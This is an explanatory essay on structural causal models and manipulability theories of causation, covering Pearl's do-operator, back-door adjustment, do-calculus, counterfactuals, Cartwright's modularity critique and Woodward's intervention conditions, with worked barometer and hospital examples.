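# Structural causal models, the do-operator and agents that learn causes by acting

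## The idea that causes are what one can change

A structural causal model is a set of equations, each describing how one quantity depends on its direct causes and on outside influences. Scientists use these models to predict what would happen if someone changed one of the quantities, and AI researchers use them to design and test agents that learn what causes what by acting. The mathematics rests on an older and simpler idea, that changing a cause is a way to change its effect. Moving a barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather, so the reading is not a cause of the weather, even though it helps predict it.

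When air pressure drops, a barometer's needle drops and a storm often follows, so a low reading is a good reason to expect a storm. But if someone opens the case and pushes the needle down with a finger, this doesn't cause a storm. Air pressure drives both the needle and the weather, and the needle has no effect on the pressure or the storm.

The chance of a storm when I see that the needle is low is therefore different from the chance of a storm if I push the needle low. Old records of readings and storms are enough to estimate the first, but they can badly mislead someone predicting the result of an action such as pushing the needle. Pearl (2014), in *The Science of Cause and Effect*, used examples from commerce. A shop can estimate from its sales data whether customers who bought one product will also buy another. It is harder to predict what will happen to sales if the shop doubles the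 price, because the new price changes the pattern that the data recorded.

On the manipulability view of causation, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. Much of the difficulty is in defining "the right way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of an experimenter who watches the air pressure and sets the barometer to match. Storms will follow the low settings, even though the needle doesn't cause them.

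### From Collingwood to Pearl

The idea developed in opposition to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hume held that people see flame and feel heat, remember the "constant conjunction" of the two, and on that basis call one the cause and the other the effect. Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a lecture he first gave in 1996, objected that the rooster's crow is in constant conjunction with the sunrise, and the barometer reading with the rain, though neither causes what follows it. Hume's account also treats people who believe in causes purely as observers, while manipulationists treat them as people who also act. Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, a thesis on manipulationist theories, considered this the deepest difference between the two views.

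R. G. Collingwood, a philosopher of history, gave the starkest version of this idea in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940). He distinguished three senses of "cause", which Popa (2016) sets out in *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation*. The first is a motive that someone gives a person for acting. The second is an event in nature that we can produce or prevent, and by which we can produce or prevent something else. The third is a natural event that gives rise to another, whatever anybody can do about it. Collingwood tied the second, manipulative sense to practical sciences such as medicine. In this sense, establishing that mosquito bites cause malaria already establishes that preventing the bites is a way of preventing malaria. "For a mere spectator there are no causes," he wrote. He accepted the awkward consequence that causes vary from person to person with what each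 can control, and that an event nobody can influence has no cause of this kind. Strandin objects that this seems to leave an illness with an untreatable genetic origin without a cause.

In 1955, Douglas Gasking compared causal knowledge to recipes. As Freundlich (1977) reports in *The Causation Recipe*, Gasking held that people call A a cause of B when making A happen is a means of making B happen. He mainly wanted to explain why causation has a direction. Iron glows when it is hot enough, and the heat and the glow arrive together, so their order in time cannot settle which is the cause. But people have a general technique for making things hot, putting them on a fire, and none for making things glow, so on his account heat is the cause. The example is weak, since anything that gets hot enough glows. Strandin also wrote Gasking's conditions in logical form and found that they prevent any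 effect from being a cause in its turn, which rules out every causal chain.

Georg Henrik von Wright's 1971 version has lasted better, because he had an argument for why people learn more by acting than by watching. If p merely happens and q follows, something else may have caused both, as falling air pressure causes both a dip in the barometer and rain. Von Wright argued that if someone brings p about by acting, there can be no such common cause. His test therefore requires people to observe a system twice, once when they leave it alone and neither p nor q occurs, and once when they produce p and see whether q follows. The surrounding conditions must also be the same both times, which nobody can guarantee.

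The inference depends on the action being independent of anything else that might cause q. Von Wright secured this independence by holding that actions, understood as actions, have no causes. But he also granted that the bodily movement in an action can have ordinary physical causes, and Strandin points out that one of those causes might also cause q.

Von Wright also had trouble with causes that people cannot bring about, such as the eruption of Vesuvius that destroyed Pompeii. He answered by breaking the disaster into smaller events that people understand from handling things, such as a falling stone killing someone or a roof giving way under a certain load. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory* objects with the case of galaxies that attract one another. If someone replies that this resembles a stone falling to earth, the resemblance lies in the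 law of gravity, and the explanation no longer involves human agency.

Philosophers were generally unpersuaded. They objected that the account was circular, since to manipulate a thing is already to cause a change in it, and that it tied causation too closely to human beings. People who ran experiments did not share these worries. Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell wrote in their influential 1979 text on experimental design that "causation implies that by varying one factor I can make another vary". In *Social Experiments*, Cook and Shadish (1994) cited Collingwood and Gasking for the theory of causation on which experiments depend. An experimenter suddenly introduces something into a running system and asks whether the outcome differs from what it would otherwise have been. Cook and Shadish acknowledged that such an experiment can establish that a job-training scheme works without revealing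 why, and that the effect may depend on local conditions the experiment never varied.

Much of the disagreement arose because the two groups wanted different things. The philosophers wanted to define causation without relying on causal concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, statisticians and experimenters wanted to know what a causal claim means and how it connects with probability and experiment. A circular definition is acceptable for that purpose if the circle is wide enough.

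Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, belongs with the second group. He thought that statistics had neglected causes partly because it lacked a notation for them. In the language of probability, one can write that mud and rain are dependent, but not that mud does not cause rain. Pearl introduced the do-operator to represent setting a variable instead of observing it. He also replaced human action with intervention, a change to a model that replaces how one or more variables get their values and leaves every other mechanism as it was. No person has to be able to carry out the intervention, so the account also covers the moon's pull on the tides. (Other writers kept closer to the philosophical question. Peter Menzies and Huw Price kept a free agent at the centre of their account, while James Woodward worked out what a change must be like to count as an intervention.) But "mechanism" is itself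 a causal word, so the account is still circular. Strandin thinks this does not trouble Pearl, because Pearl defines causal *effects* by interventions without holding that causation itself depends on anyone's being able to intervene.

### The gardener and the rival accounts

Philosophers who follow Hume hold a regularity theory, on which, roughly, one event causes another if events like the first are regularly followed by events like the second. The standard counterexample is that a falling barometer is regularly followed by a storm but doesn't cause it. Defenders of the theory therefore have to add conditions to exclude cases where two events merely share a common cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* explains that, on physical-process theories, causation consists in processes and what they transmit, such as energy.

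The process and manipulative accounts give different verdicts when a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies. On a simple process theory, the failure to water did not cause the death, because no energy passed from the gardener to the plant. The manipulative account counts it as a cause, because watering would have kept the plant alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to show that the manipulative account has content despite its circularity, since it can conflict with a rival account. It remains open which verdict is right about causation in general, but only the manipulative verdict helps someone trying to keep the plant alive.

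### Probabilities and causal graphs

Some vocabulary makes the barometer exact. A *variable* is a quantity that can take different values: here the pressure (low or high), the needle (low or high) and the storm (yes or no). Suppose a weather station keeps records for 1,000 days, with these invented but convenient results:

| Pressure | Needle | Days | Days with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 180 | 126 |
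| low | high | 20 | 14 |
| high | low | 80 | 4 |
| high | high | 720 | 36 |

The *joint probability* of some values is the probability that they occur together. On 130 of the 1,000 days, the needle is low and a storm comes, so P(needle low, storm) = 0.13. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. The needle is low on 260 days, and 130 of those have storms, so P(storm | needle low) = 130/260 = 0.50. Storms come on only 18 percent of all days (180 of 1,000), so they are much more common on days when the needle is low.

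On low-pressure days, storms come 70 percent of the time whether the needle is low (126 of 180) or high (14 of 20). On high-pressure days the figure is 5 percent either way. Once the pressure is known, the needle doesn't help predict storms. Needle and storm are therefore *conditionally independent* given pressure, although they are correlated overall.

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes, and with no cycles. The barometer's graph has two arrows, pressure → needle and pressure → storm. The direct causes of a variable are its *parents*, so the needle and the storm each have one parent, pressure. Pressure is also a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables correlated even if neither causes the other. According to the graph, pushing the needle down with a finger every day does not change the pressure, so storms still occur on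 18 percent of days, not 50.

The records alone do not establish the graph, however. If the needle drove the pressure and the pressure drove the storm, in a chain, needle and storm would also be independent given pressure. The problem is already there with two variables. For any A and B,

P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B).

Read from left to right, the first product describes a world in which A comes about first and B depends on it. The second describes the reverse. Both products always give the same joint probabilities.

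With the station's numbers, one may suppose that pressure is low with probability 0.20 and that the needle follows it, reading low with probability 0.90 under low pressure and 0.10 under high. Or one may suppose that the needle is low with probability 0.26 and that the pressure follows *it*, being low with probability 0.69 when the needle is low and 0.03 when it is high. Either story yields 180 days in 1,000 with both low, and matches every other count of pressure and needle as well. More days of the same records would not help. Only when somebody acts do the stories come apart (the figures assume no hidden confounder):

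| What someone does | If pressure drives the needle | If the needle drives the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Only watches | both low on 18% of days | both low on 18% of days |
| Pushes the needle low | pressure low on 20% of days | pressure low on 69% of days |
| Lowers the pressure | needle low on 90% of days | needle low on 26% of days |

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a *Markov equivalence class*. The smallest example is A → B and B → A. Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, wrote in 1911 that the relation between two things always reduces to a table of how often their values occur together. Pearl quotes him at length as the man who drove causes out of statistics. The two stories about the barometer fit the same table but imply different results when someone changes the reading with a finger.

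### Why a builder of agents should care

An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a program that sets prices. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions based on what it has observed. Its *reward* is a number that scores how well things are going, and the designer wants a policy that yields a high reward. Pearl imagined a robot trying to make sense of a kitchen or a laboratory with "limited actions and noisy observations". He asked how it should acquire causal information by interacting with its surroundings, and how it should use causal information that its programmer supplies. He pointed out that economists and epidemiologists are in the same position as the robot.

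Choosing a policy means comparing what different actions would cause, so an agent that can only predict from observation is liable to choose badly. Suppose an agent earns reward for every day without a storm, and has the station's records and a motor that can hold the needle in place. In the records, storms came on 7 percent of the days when the needle was high (50 of 740). If the agent treats that figure as the storm rate it would get by holding the needle high, it will do so every day and expect 7 storms in the next hundred days, but there will be about 18.

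The mistake is harmful, but those hundred days also provide a kind of data the station never had. The agent set the needle without regard to the weather, and the storms came at their usual rate. This is evidence against the chain in which the needle causes the pressure and the pressure causes the storm, even though that chain fits all 1,000 days of observation perfectly.

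## How the do-operator changes a model

When the agent's motor holds the needle high, air pressure stops determining the reading, but it still brings storms as it did before. A structural causal model (SCM) gives each of these dependences its own equation, so that one can change while the other stays the same. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define an SCM by four things:

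- U, the outside variables, whose values come from factors that the model does not explain;
- V, the modelled variables, whose values the model does explain;
- F, a set of functions, one for each modelled variable, which compute its value from its parents and from the outside variables that affect it directly;
- P(U), a probability distribution over the outside variables.

The equation for a modelled variable V_i has the form

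v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i),

where pa_i stands for the values of its parents and u_i for the values of its outside variables. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program: compute the right-hand side, then give the result to the variable on the left. All the chance in the model comes from P(U). Once the outside variables have their values, the functions determine everything else. The causal graph also follows from the functions, with an arrow from A to B whenever A appears in B's function.

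### Replacing one equation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill to show how an intervention changes the equations. The variables for the knob, gas level and flame range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the one for the meat ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no.

gas level = gas connected × knob

flame = gas level × igniter

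meat cooked = flame × meat on grill

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the gas level and the flame are both 3 and the meat comes out well done. The intervention do(flame = 1) then takes four steps:

1. Delete the equation for the flame.
2. Write flame = 1 in its place.
3. Keep the other equations and the outside variables as they were.
4. Recompute everything.

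Intervening on the flame removes the graph's arrows into it from the gas level and the igniter, but keeps the arrow from the flame to the meat. The intervention affects only variables downstream of the flame, so the meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3.

Economists were the first to represent an intervention by changing a model's equations. Bareinboim and colleagues trace the idea to Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, and Robert Strotz and Herman Wold called it "wiping out" an equation in 1960. Pearl credits a slide Peter Spirtes showed at a 1991 congress in Uppsala, which illustrated how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable.

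### A treatment that seems to do harm

The same four steps work when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose half the patients in a hospital are severely ill (Z = 1) and half mildly ill (Z = 0). Doctors treat 80 percent of severe cases and 20 percent of mild ones. X = 1 means that a patient gets the treatment, and Y = 1 that the patient recovers. Let U_Z, U_X and U_Y be independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The equations are

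Z = 1 if U_Z < 0.5, otherwise 0

X = 1 if U_X < 0.2 + 0.6Z, otherwise 0

Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.8 + 0.1X − 0.5Z, otherwise 0.

In a typical 1,000 patients, they produce these results:

| Illness | Treatment | Patients | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild | yes | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| mild | no | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| severe | yes | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| severe | no | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Of the 500 treated patients, 250 recover, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.50. Of the 500 untreated patients, 350 recover, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.70. The treatment looks harmful, although it raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both mild and severe cases.

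To find what would happen if the hospital treated everyone, we replace the equation for X with X = 1. Half the patients are still severely ill, because the equation for Z has not changed. Of the 500 mild cases, 450 recover, and of the 500 severe cases, 200 do, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.65. With X = 0 instead, 400 mild and 150 severe cases recover, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.55, and the treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.10.

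The reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, occurs because 80 percent of treated patients in the records are severely ill, compared with only 20 percent of untreated patients. Comparing the two groups therefore mostly compares severe illness with mild illness. Under the intervention, half the patients are severely ill whether the hospital treats everyone or no one.

Confounding can also make a harmful policy look good. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where 74 percent of patients who take a drug survive, against 32 percent of those who don't. But 25 percent would survive if everybody took it, and 40 percent if nobody did. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. The doctors prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have, so most of the patients who take it benefit.

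The *truncated factorisation* expresses the same change in terms of probabilities. When nobody intervenes, the equations in the treatment example give the *observational distribution*

P(z, x, y) = P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z).

The middle factor describes how doctors choose whom to treat. The intervention do(X = x) removes that choice, and so removes the factor:

P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) × P(y | x, z).

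An *interventional distribution* is the product of P(v_i | pa_i) over every variable the intervention does not set, with the chosen values substituted wherever the variables it does set appear as parents. The formula requires the outside variables to be independent of one another and each to affect only one modelled variable.

### Hard, soft and shift interventions

Treating everyone is a *hard intervention*, which fixes a variable's value and cuts it off from its parents:

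X = 1.

A *soft intervention* changes how a variable depends on its parents without necessarily cutting it off from them. If a new guideline tells doctors to treat every severe case, and they go on treating a fifth of mild cases, the equation becomes

X = 1 if U_X < 0.2 + 0.8Z, otherwise 0.

Replacing the old P(x | z) in the product with the new one gives a predicted rise in recovery from 60 to 61 percent of all patients. The treatment nevertheless looks worse in the records than before, because every untreated patient is a mild case. Now 48 percent of treated patients recover, against 80 percent of untreated ones.

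A *shift intervention* is a soft intervention that adds a fixed amount to whatever the old equation would have produced. It needs a numerical variable, such as a dose D in milligrams. If doctors normally set D = 10 + 20Z + U_D, an instruction to add 5 milligrams to every dose gives

D = 10 + 20Z + U_D + 5.

Severe cases still get 20 milligrams more than mild ones on average.

In a randomised trial, a coin toss determines who gets the treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as replacing the treatment's function with a random source that is uncorrelated with everything else in the system. The trial applies do(X = 1) to some patients and do(X = 0) to the others.

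### Predicting an intervention from records

The hospital did not need a trial to find the figures of 65 and 55 percent. It needed its records and the graph. Adding up the truncated factorisation over mild and severe cases gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z),

where Σ_z means "add up over the values of z". For treatment, this is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) has the same form, except that it weights each recovery rate by P(z | x), the share of mild or severe cases among patients with that treatment. That gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50.

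The formula with P(z) is called *back-door adjustment*. A path is any chain of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and a back-door path is one that starts with an arrow into the treatment, such as X ← Z → Y. Observing the middle variable blocks a path of the form A → B → C or A ← B → C, just as knowing the pressure removes the correlation between the needle and the storm. But when both arrows point into the middle variable, as in A → B ← C, the path is blocked until someone observes B or one of its effects. In the grill, the gas level and the igniter are independent, but someone who sees that the gas is on and the flame is out can infer that nobody pressed the igniter.

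Adjusting for a set of variables gives the right answer if the treatment affects none of them and they block every back-door path between treatment and outcome. Scientists had used the adjustment formula long before Pearl published this criterion in 1993. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the criterion gave scientists a transparent way to judge whether their assumptions justified the formula.

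Pearl's *do-calculus* (1995) covers a wider range of graphs, using three rules for rewriting expressions that contain a do-operator. Let Y, X, A and W be disjoint sets of variables, with X set by intervention and W observed.

- Rule 1 permits ignoring an observation: P(y | do(x), a, w) = P(y | do(x), w). It applies if X and W block every path between A and Y once one has cut the arrows into X.
- Rule 2 permits treating an action as an observation: P(y | do(x), do(a), w) = P(y | do(x), a, w). It applies if X and W block every path between A and Y once one has cut the arrows into X and the arrows out of A.
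- Rule 3 permits ignoring an action: P(y | do(x), do(a), w) = P(y | do(x), w). It applies if X and W block every path between A and Y once one has cut the arrows into X, and then the arrows into those members of A that are not ancestors of W (that is, from which no chain of forward arrows leads to W).

Cutting the arrows out of A, as in rule 2, leaves only the back-door paths between A and Y. If nothing gets through those, seeing A and setting A have the same implications for Y. The treatment example uses two of the rules:

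P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x)), by ordinary probability

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z), by rule 3, since treatment does not affect severity

= Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z), by rule 2, since severity blocks the only back-door path.

The rules can find formulas where adjustment for recorded variables fails. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a chain W → A → X → Y in which one hidden cause also links W to X, and another links W to Y. Adjusting for W, for A or for both leaves a back-door path between X and Y open. But A affects Y only through X, so rule 3 allows one to add do(a) to the expression. Rule 2 then turns do(x) into an observation, and adjustment for W takes care of do(a). The result is

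P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(x, y | a, w) P(w) / Σ_w P(x | a, w) P(w).

In 2006, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, and independently Huang and Valtorta in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, proved that the do-calculus is *complete* for this kind of problem, meaning that if the graph and the full observational distribution determine an effect, the three rules and ordinary probability are enough to derive a formula for it. The rules need at least a partial graph, though Hitchcock (2018), in *Supplement to Causal Models*, mentions weaker versions that use only the causal structure one can reliably infer from the data.

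Completeness can fail when the data come in pieces. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, consider four recorded variables, with arrows A → C and B → D and a hidden common cause of A and B. Someone has separate tables for the pairs A and B, A and D, and B and C, and wants the joint distribution of C and D. The three tables determine the answer, but no sequence of the rules reaches it. In the symmetrical cases that Kivva and colleagues use for the proof, the correlation between C and D equals

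corr(B, C) × corr(A, D) / corr(A, B).

If A and B are uncorrelated, this becomes 0/0, although the right answer is 0. The rules produce only formulas that add, subtract, multiply and divide, and no single formula of that kind works for every model. One has to solve a set of linear equations instead.

### When the agent has to act

Now suppose the hospital never recorded severity, so its records contain only the recovery rates of 50 percent with treatment and 70 percent without. These rates could arise because the treatment helped but doctors gave it mostly to severe cases, or because the treatment did harm and doctors chose patients at random. No formula that uses only these records can give the treatment's correct effect in both situations.

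Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models with the same graph, in which X affects Y and a hidden variable H affects both. H is a fair coin flip, and X copies it. When X matches H, Y depends on X and a second random variable in the same way in both models. When X and H differ, Y is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. X and H never differ without an intervention, so no amount of observation can distinguish the models. Under do(X = 1), X and H differ half the time, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1/8 in the first model and 5/8 in the second.

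An agent that can set X will soon find out which model is right. In 40 trials with X = 1, Y = 1 should occur about 5 times under one model and about 25 times under the other. In the hospital example, assigning treatment to each new patient by coin toss would reveal the recovery rates of 65 and 55 percent, even if no one measured severity. Because the do-calculus is complete for this problem, an agent with a correct graph can also work out in advance when its records are not enough and it must either act or measure something more.

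### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. *Seeing* concerns what one thing indicates about another, such as how likely a treated patient is to recover (50 percent). *Doing* concerns what would happen under an intervention, such as how many would recover if the hospital treated everyone (65 percent). *Imagining otherwise* concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a severely ill patient who went untreated and did not recover would have recovered with treatment.

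Such a question is a *counterfactual*. No experiment can answer it directly, because nobody can go back and treat the same patient at the same moment. A complete SCM can answer it in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. Abduction uses what happened to update the probabilities of the outside variables. An untreated severe case recovers if U_Y is below 0.3. This patient did not recover, so U_Y must lie between 0.3 and 1.
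2. Action replaces the equation for treatment with X = 1.
3. Prediction recomputes the outcome with the updated outside variables. A treated severe case recovers if U_Y is below 0.4. The chance that a number spread evenly between 0.3 and 1 falls below 0.4 is 0.1/0.7, or about 14 percent.

A new severe case has a 40 percent chance of recovering with treatment. This patient's chance is lower because the failure to recover is evidence of a high U_Y.

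The answer depends on details of the equations that no trial can test. Suppose each patient has two independent random numbers instead of a single U_Y, one that affects recovery with treatment and one that affects recovery without it. Every recovery rate stays the same, both in the hospital's records and in any trial. But a patient's failure to recover without treatment no longer tells us anything about what treatment would have done, and the answer becomes 40 percent. Other equations that fit all the same trials give answers anywhere from 14 to 57 percent.

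Bareinboim and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a trial in which the survival rate is 50% with or without the treatment. In one SCM that fits this result, the treatment does nothing. In another, it saves everyone who would have died without it and kills the rest. If a treated patient dies, the probability that they would have survived untreated is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

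Bareinboim and colleagues' *causal hierarchy theorem* shows that such gaps are normal. For any SCM, there is another with the same observational distribution but different effects of interventions. For almost any SCM, there is another that gives the same results for every intervention but a different answer to some counterfactual. "Almost any" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. To prove the first claim, they construct a model in which a single hidden variable causes all the others, so the correlations remain but intervening on one observed variable no longer affects the rest. To prove the second, they change how a few rare kinds of individual respond, in ways that cancel out in every experiment.

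The theorem is about what data can establish without causal assumptions. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had already summed up the point in 1989 as "no causes in, no causes out". Back-door adjustment does not conflict with the theorem, because it used a causal graph as well as observational data to calculate the effect of an intervention.

### Can mechanisms change one at a time?

Cartwright is also a leading critic of *modularity*, the assumption that each mechanism could change without disturbing the others. Replacing one equation and keeping the rest depends on this assumption. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argued that many ordinary causal systems are not modular. Her main target was the idea that every effect has its own cause, through which someone could change it separately.

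Cartwright's example is a toaster. When a lever moves, it pushes the toast rack open and also breaks an electrical circuit. The lever causes the rack to move, but the two are bolted together, so nothing in a working toaster moves the rack alone. Cartwright doesn't think the bolt counts as a separate cause of the rack's movement, because it is part of what makes this object a toaster with these causal laws, not one of the causes operating within it. She also imagines a device sealed in a vacuum so that nobody can reach one part of the mechanism without disturbing all of them. If causation required modularity, either nobody could build such a device or nothing inside it would cause anything, and she finds both conclusions strange.

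The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that two effects of the same lever will still differ in what else they depend on, including what could disturb them. Cartwright answered that a disturbance often breaks the connection between cause and effect. Modularity, in her sense, requires something that adds to or subtracts from the effect while the connection holds.

In *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, Pearl (2007) responded that replacing an equation is an operation on symbols and does not assume that anyone can carry out the intervention. No law or campaign can simply stop people from smoking, but scientists can still define the effect of smoking on cancer and sometimes estimate it from feasible experiments.

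Pearl also disputed a later example of Cartwright's, a carburettor in which the shape of one chamber enters into several causal laws. She held that nobody could change one of those laws without redesigning the chamber and so changing the others. He compared this to two falling objects, with accelerations a₁ = g and a₂ = g. Nobody can change gravity for only one of them, but a person can catch the first object. Its equation becomes a₁ = 0, and the second object keeps falling. The hand adds a force that cancels the pull of gravity on the first object, leaving g unchanged. In the same way, a flow regulator could hold the carburettor's gas flow constant without changing the chamber.

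This answer works for the carburettor but not for the toaster. Grabbing the rack also stops the lever, and removing the bolt makes it a different machine. Pearl's point about symbols still allows a modeller to write "rack = open" and leave the lever's equation alone, but no experiment on the intact toaster could confirm the altered model's predictions.

Other defenders have tried to give modularity a firmer basis. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) conceded that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument from modularity to the causal Markov condition, and they rebuilt the argument. Under that condition, a variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its parents. Gallow's *A Theory of Structural Determination* defines what makes a structural equation correct so that any correct model is modular, but a modeller still has to find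 out whether a given set of equations is correct.

Cartwright thinks people can learn about causes and use them without modularity. Suppose that turning a handle by one unit raises X by b, and that each unit of X raises Y by c. If the handle affects only X, Y rises by bc, and dividing by b gives c. If the handle also raises Y by k through some other route, Y rises by bc + k. An experimenter who knows k can subtract it and still find c. In drug trials, being looked after can help patients recover whether or not the drug works, so researchers give the control group a dummy treatment to make this extra effect the same in both groups. Cartwright grants that randomised experiments are easier when k is zero. An agent whose actions all change several things at once can still discover what X does to Y, but only if it can measure the other effects of its actions or balance them out.

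## What makes an action an intervention

An action is something an agent does in the world, such as pressing a lever, handing out a pill or changing a price, while an intervention is a change to a model. The do-operator defines that change precisely: it replaces one equation and leaves the rest alone. To learn from its own behaviour, an agent also has to know which of its actions work this way. One answer is that all free actions do.

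The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price gave this answer its best-known form in a 1993 paper, "Causation as a Secondary Quality". On their account, an event A causes a distinct event B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. They introduced *agent probabilities* to define "effective". The agent probability of B given A is the probability that B would occur if someone freely chose to make A happen, so that A's history begins with that choice. A causes B if this agent probability is higher than the ordinary probability of B. If the two are equal, A is only a spurious cause.

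If someone pushes the barometer's needle low on a whim, the probability of a storm stays at its usual 18 percent. The low needle is therefore only a spurious cause of storms, however well it predicts them in the records. Correlations like this one had long been a problem for theories that define causes simply as events that raise the probability of their effects. Price (1991) argued in *Agency and Probabilistic Causality* that an appeal to agency would solve this problem.

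But to bring something about is to cause it, so the definition seems to rely on the idea it should explain. Menzies and Price replied with a comparison to colour. On one familiar theory, a thing is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. That sounds circular too, but a child can learn what "looks red" means by being shown a few tomatoes. Similarly, they argued, everyone has experience from an early age of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, and can learn from it what it is to bring something about without already having a concept of causation.

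James Woodward doubted this, because much of what people learn about causes consists of skills and habits that don't come from any conscious experience. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, answered that he and Menzies had meant "experience" in the sense of a job advertisement that asks for teaching experience, which means having taught rather than having watched others teach. Price also gave up the part of the original project that tried to define causation, and aimed only to explain why creatures like us came to use the concept. That explanation requires our ancestors to have been agents, but not to have thought of themselves as agents. Because it doesn't define causation, whoever gives it can use the word "cause" without circularity.

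### Free acts that mislead

The account also gives some wrong answers. The experimenter described earlier sets the barometer to match the air pressure, low on every low-pressure day and high on every other day. Storms follow 70 percent of the low settings and 5 percent of the high ones. Setting the needle low therefore appears to raise the probability of a storm from 18 percent, the rate across all days, to 70 percent, and the needle wrongly passes the test for a cause.

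Nobody forced the experimenter to do this. Some philosophers hold that a free act must also be undetermined, but Woodward points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject that even an undetermined act could be correlated with the pressure. One can also require that the act be uncorrelated with anything else that causes the effect, as some of Price's early work suggests. But that requirement has little to do with freedom as people usually understand it, since a coin toss, which has no will, would satisfy it.

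A coin toss doesn't deal with the other counterexample, in which a drug does nothing but patients get better because someone gave them a pill. Suppose a coin decided who got the pill, and 65 out of 100 patients recovered with it and 50 out of 100 without it. The experimenter acted freely, and the choice had no connection with how ill anyone was, but taking the drug still goes with a higher rate of recovery.

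Price accepted that cases like these call for a correction, and thought he could make one and keep the comparison with colour. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in which a man in a tie shop learns to correct his first judgement of a tie's colour for unusual lighting. On his account, people likewise start by trusting their own actions to show what causes what, and later learn when not to. That is plausible as a history of the concept of causation, but the experimenter with the pill still needs to know what correction to make.

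### Woodward and Hitchcock's conditions

Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, developed a definition with three variables. X is the suspected cause and Y the suspected effect, while I is whatever sets X, such as a finger on the needle or a coin toss. I counts as an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

- M1: I is the only cause of X, which no longer depends on its previous causes.
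- M2: I does not directly cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M4: I leaves every other cause of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

M3 rules out the experimenter who watches the pressure, because the pressure determines where the experimenter's finger puts the needle and also causes storms independently of the needle. Woodward describes a drug trial that fails for the same reason. The experimenter decides who gets the drug and is unconsciously influenced by how healthy the patients look, so the treated patients might have done better even without it.

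M2 rules out giving the inert drug as an intervention, because handing over the pill affects recovery by a route that doesn't pass through the drug. If everyone gets a pill and a coin toss determines only what is in it, the expectation of getting better no longer differs between the groups. M4 covers side effects on other causes. If the hospital moves everyone who takes the drug to a quieter ward, and quiet helps people recover, the comparison is unfair even if nobody believes in the pill.

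Suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether a motor should hold the needle low or high, but the motor is weak. On a random half of the days it slips, and the pressure moves the needle as usual. This violates only M1. Storms come on 29 percent of the days when the needle ends up low and 11 percent of the days when it ends up high, because the pressure still influences the reading.

The experiment is still useful, however. Someone who sorts the days by how the coin landed, ignoring where the needle ended up, will find storms on 18 percent of days in both groups. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines have studied what people can learn from such partial control, called a soft intervention. One example is an experiment that adds random amounts to people's existing income. The old causes of income still operate, but the added money is independent of them.

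Because the conditions mention Y, the same act can be an intervention with respect to one effect but not another. Swallowing a pill may be an intervention on drug intake with respect to the level of the drug in the blood, which expectations don't alter. It may still fail M2 with respect to recovery, because expecting to get better can itself affect recovery.

Pearl's definition needs no I, because the modeller simply replaces the equation for X and it doesn't matter what could have produced the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a *setting* intervention. The side effects that M2 to M4 exclude never arise, because the modeller stipulates that no other equation changes. This makes calculation simple, but M1 to M4 are more useful to an agent about to push a real needle, because they describe what could go wrong.

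There is also a difference over what counts as the effect. Suppose Y = aX + U, where U stands for all the other influences on Y. If someone sets X to x, Pearl's causal effect is the resulting distribution of ax + U, which includes whatever U contributes. Woodward prefers to compare two settings in the same circumstances. Changing X from x′ to x changes Y by

(ax + U) − (ax′ + U) = a(x − x′),

and U drops out.

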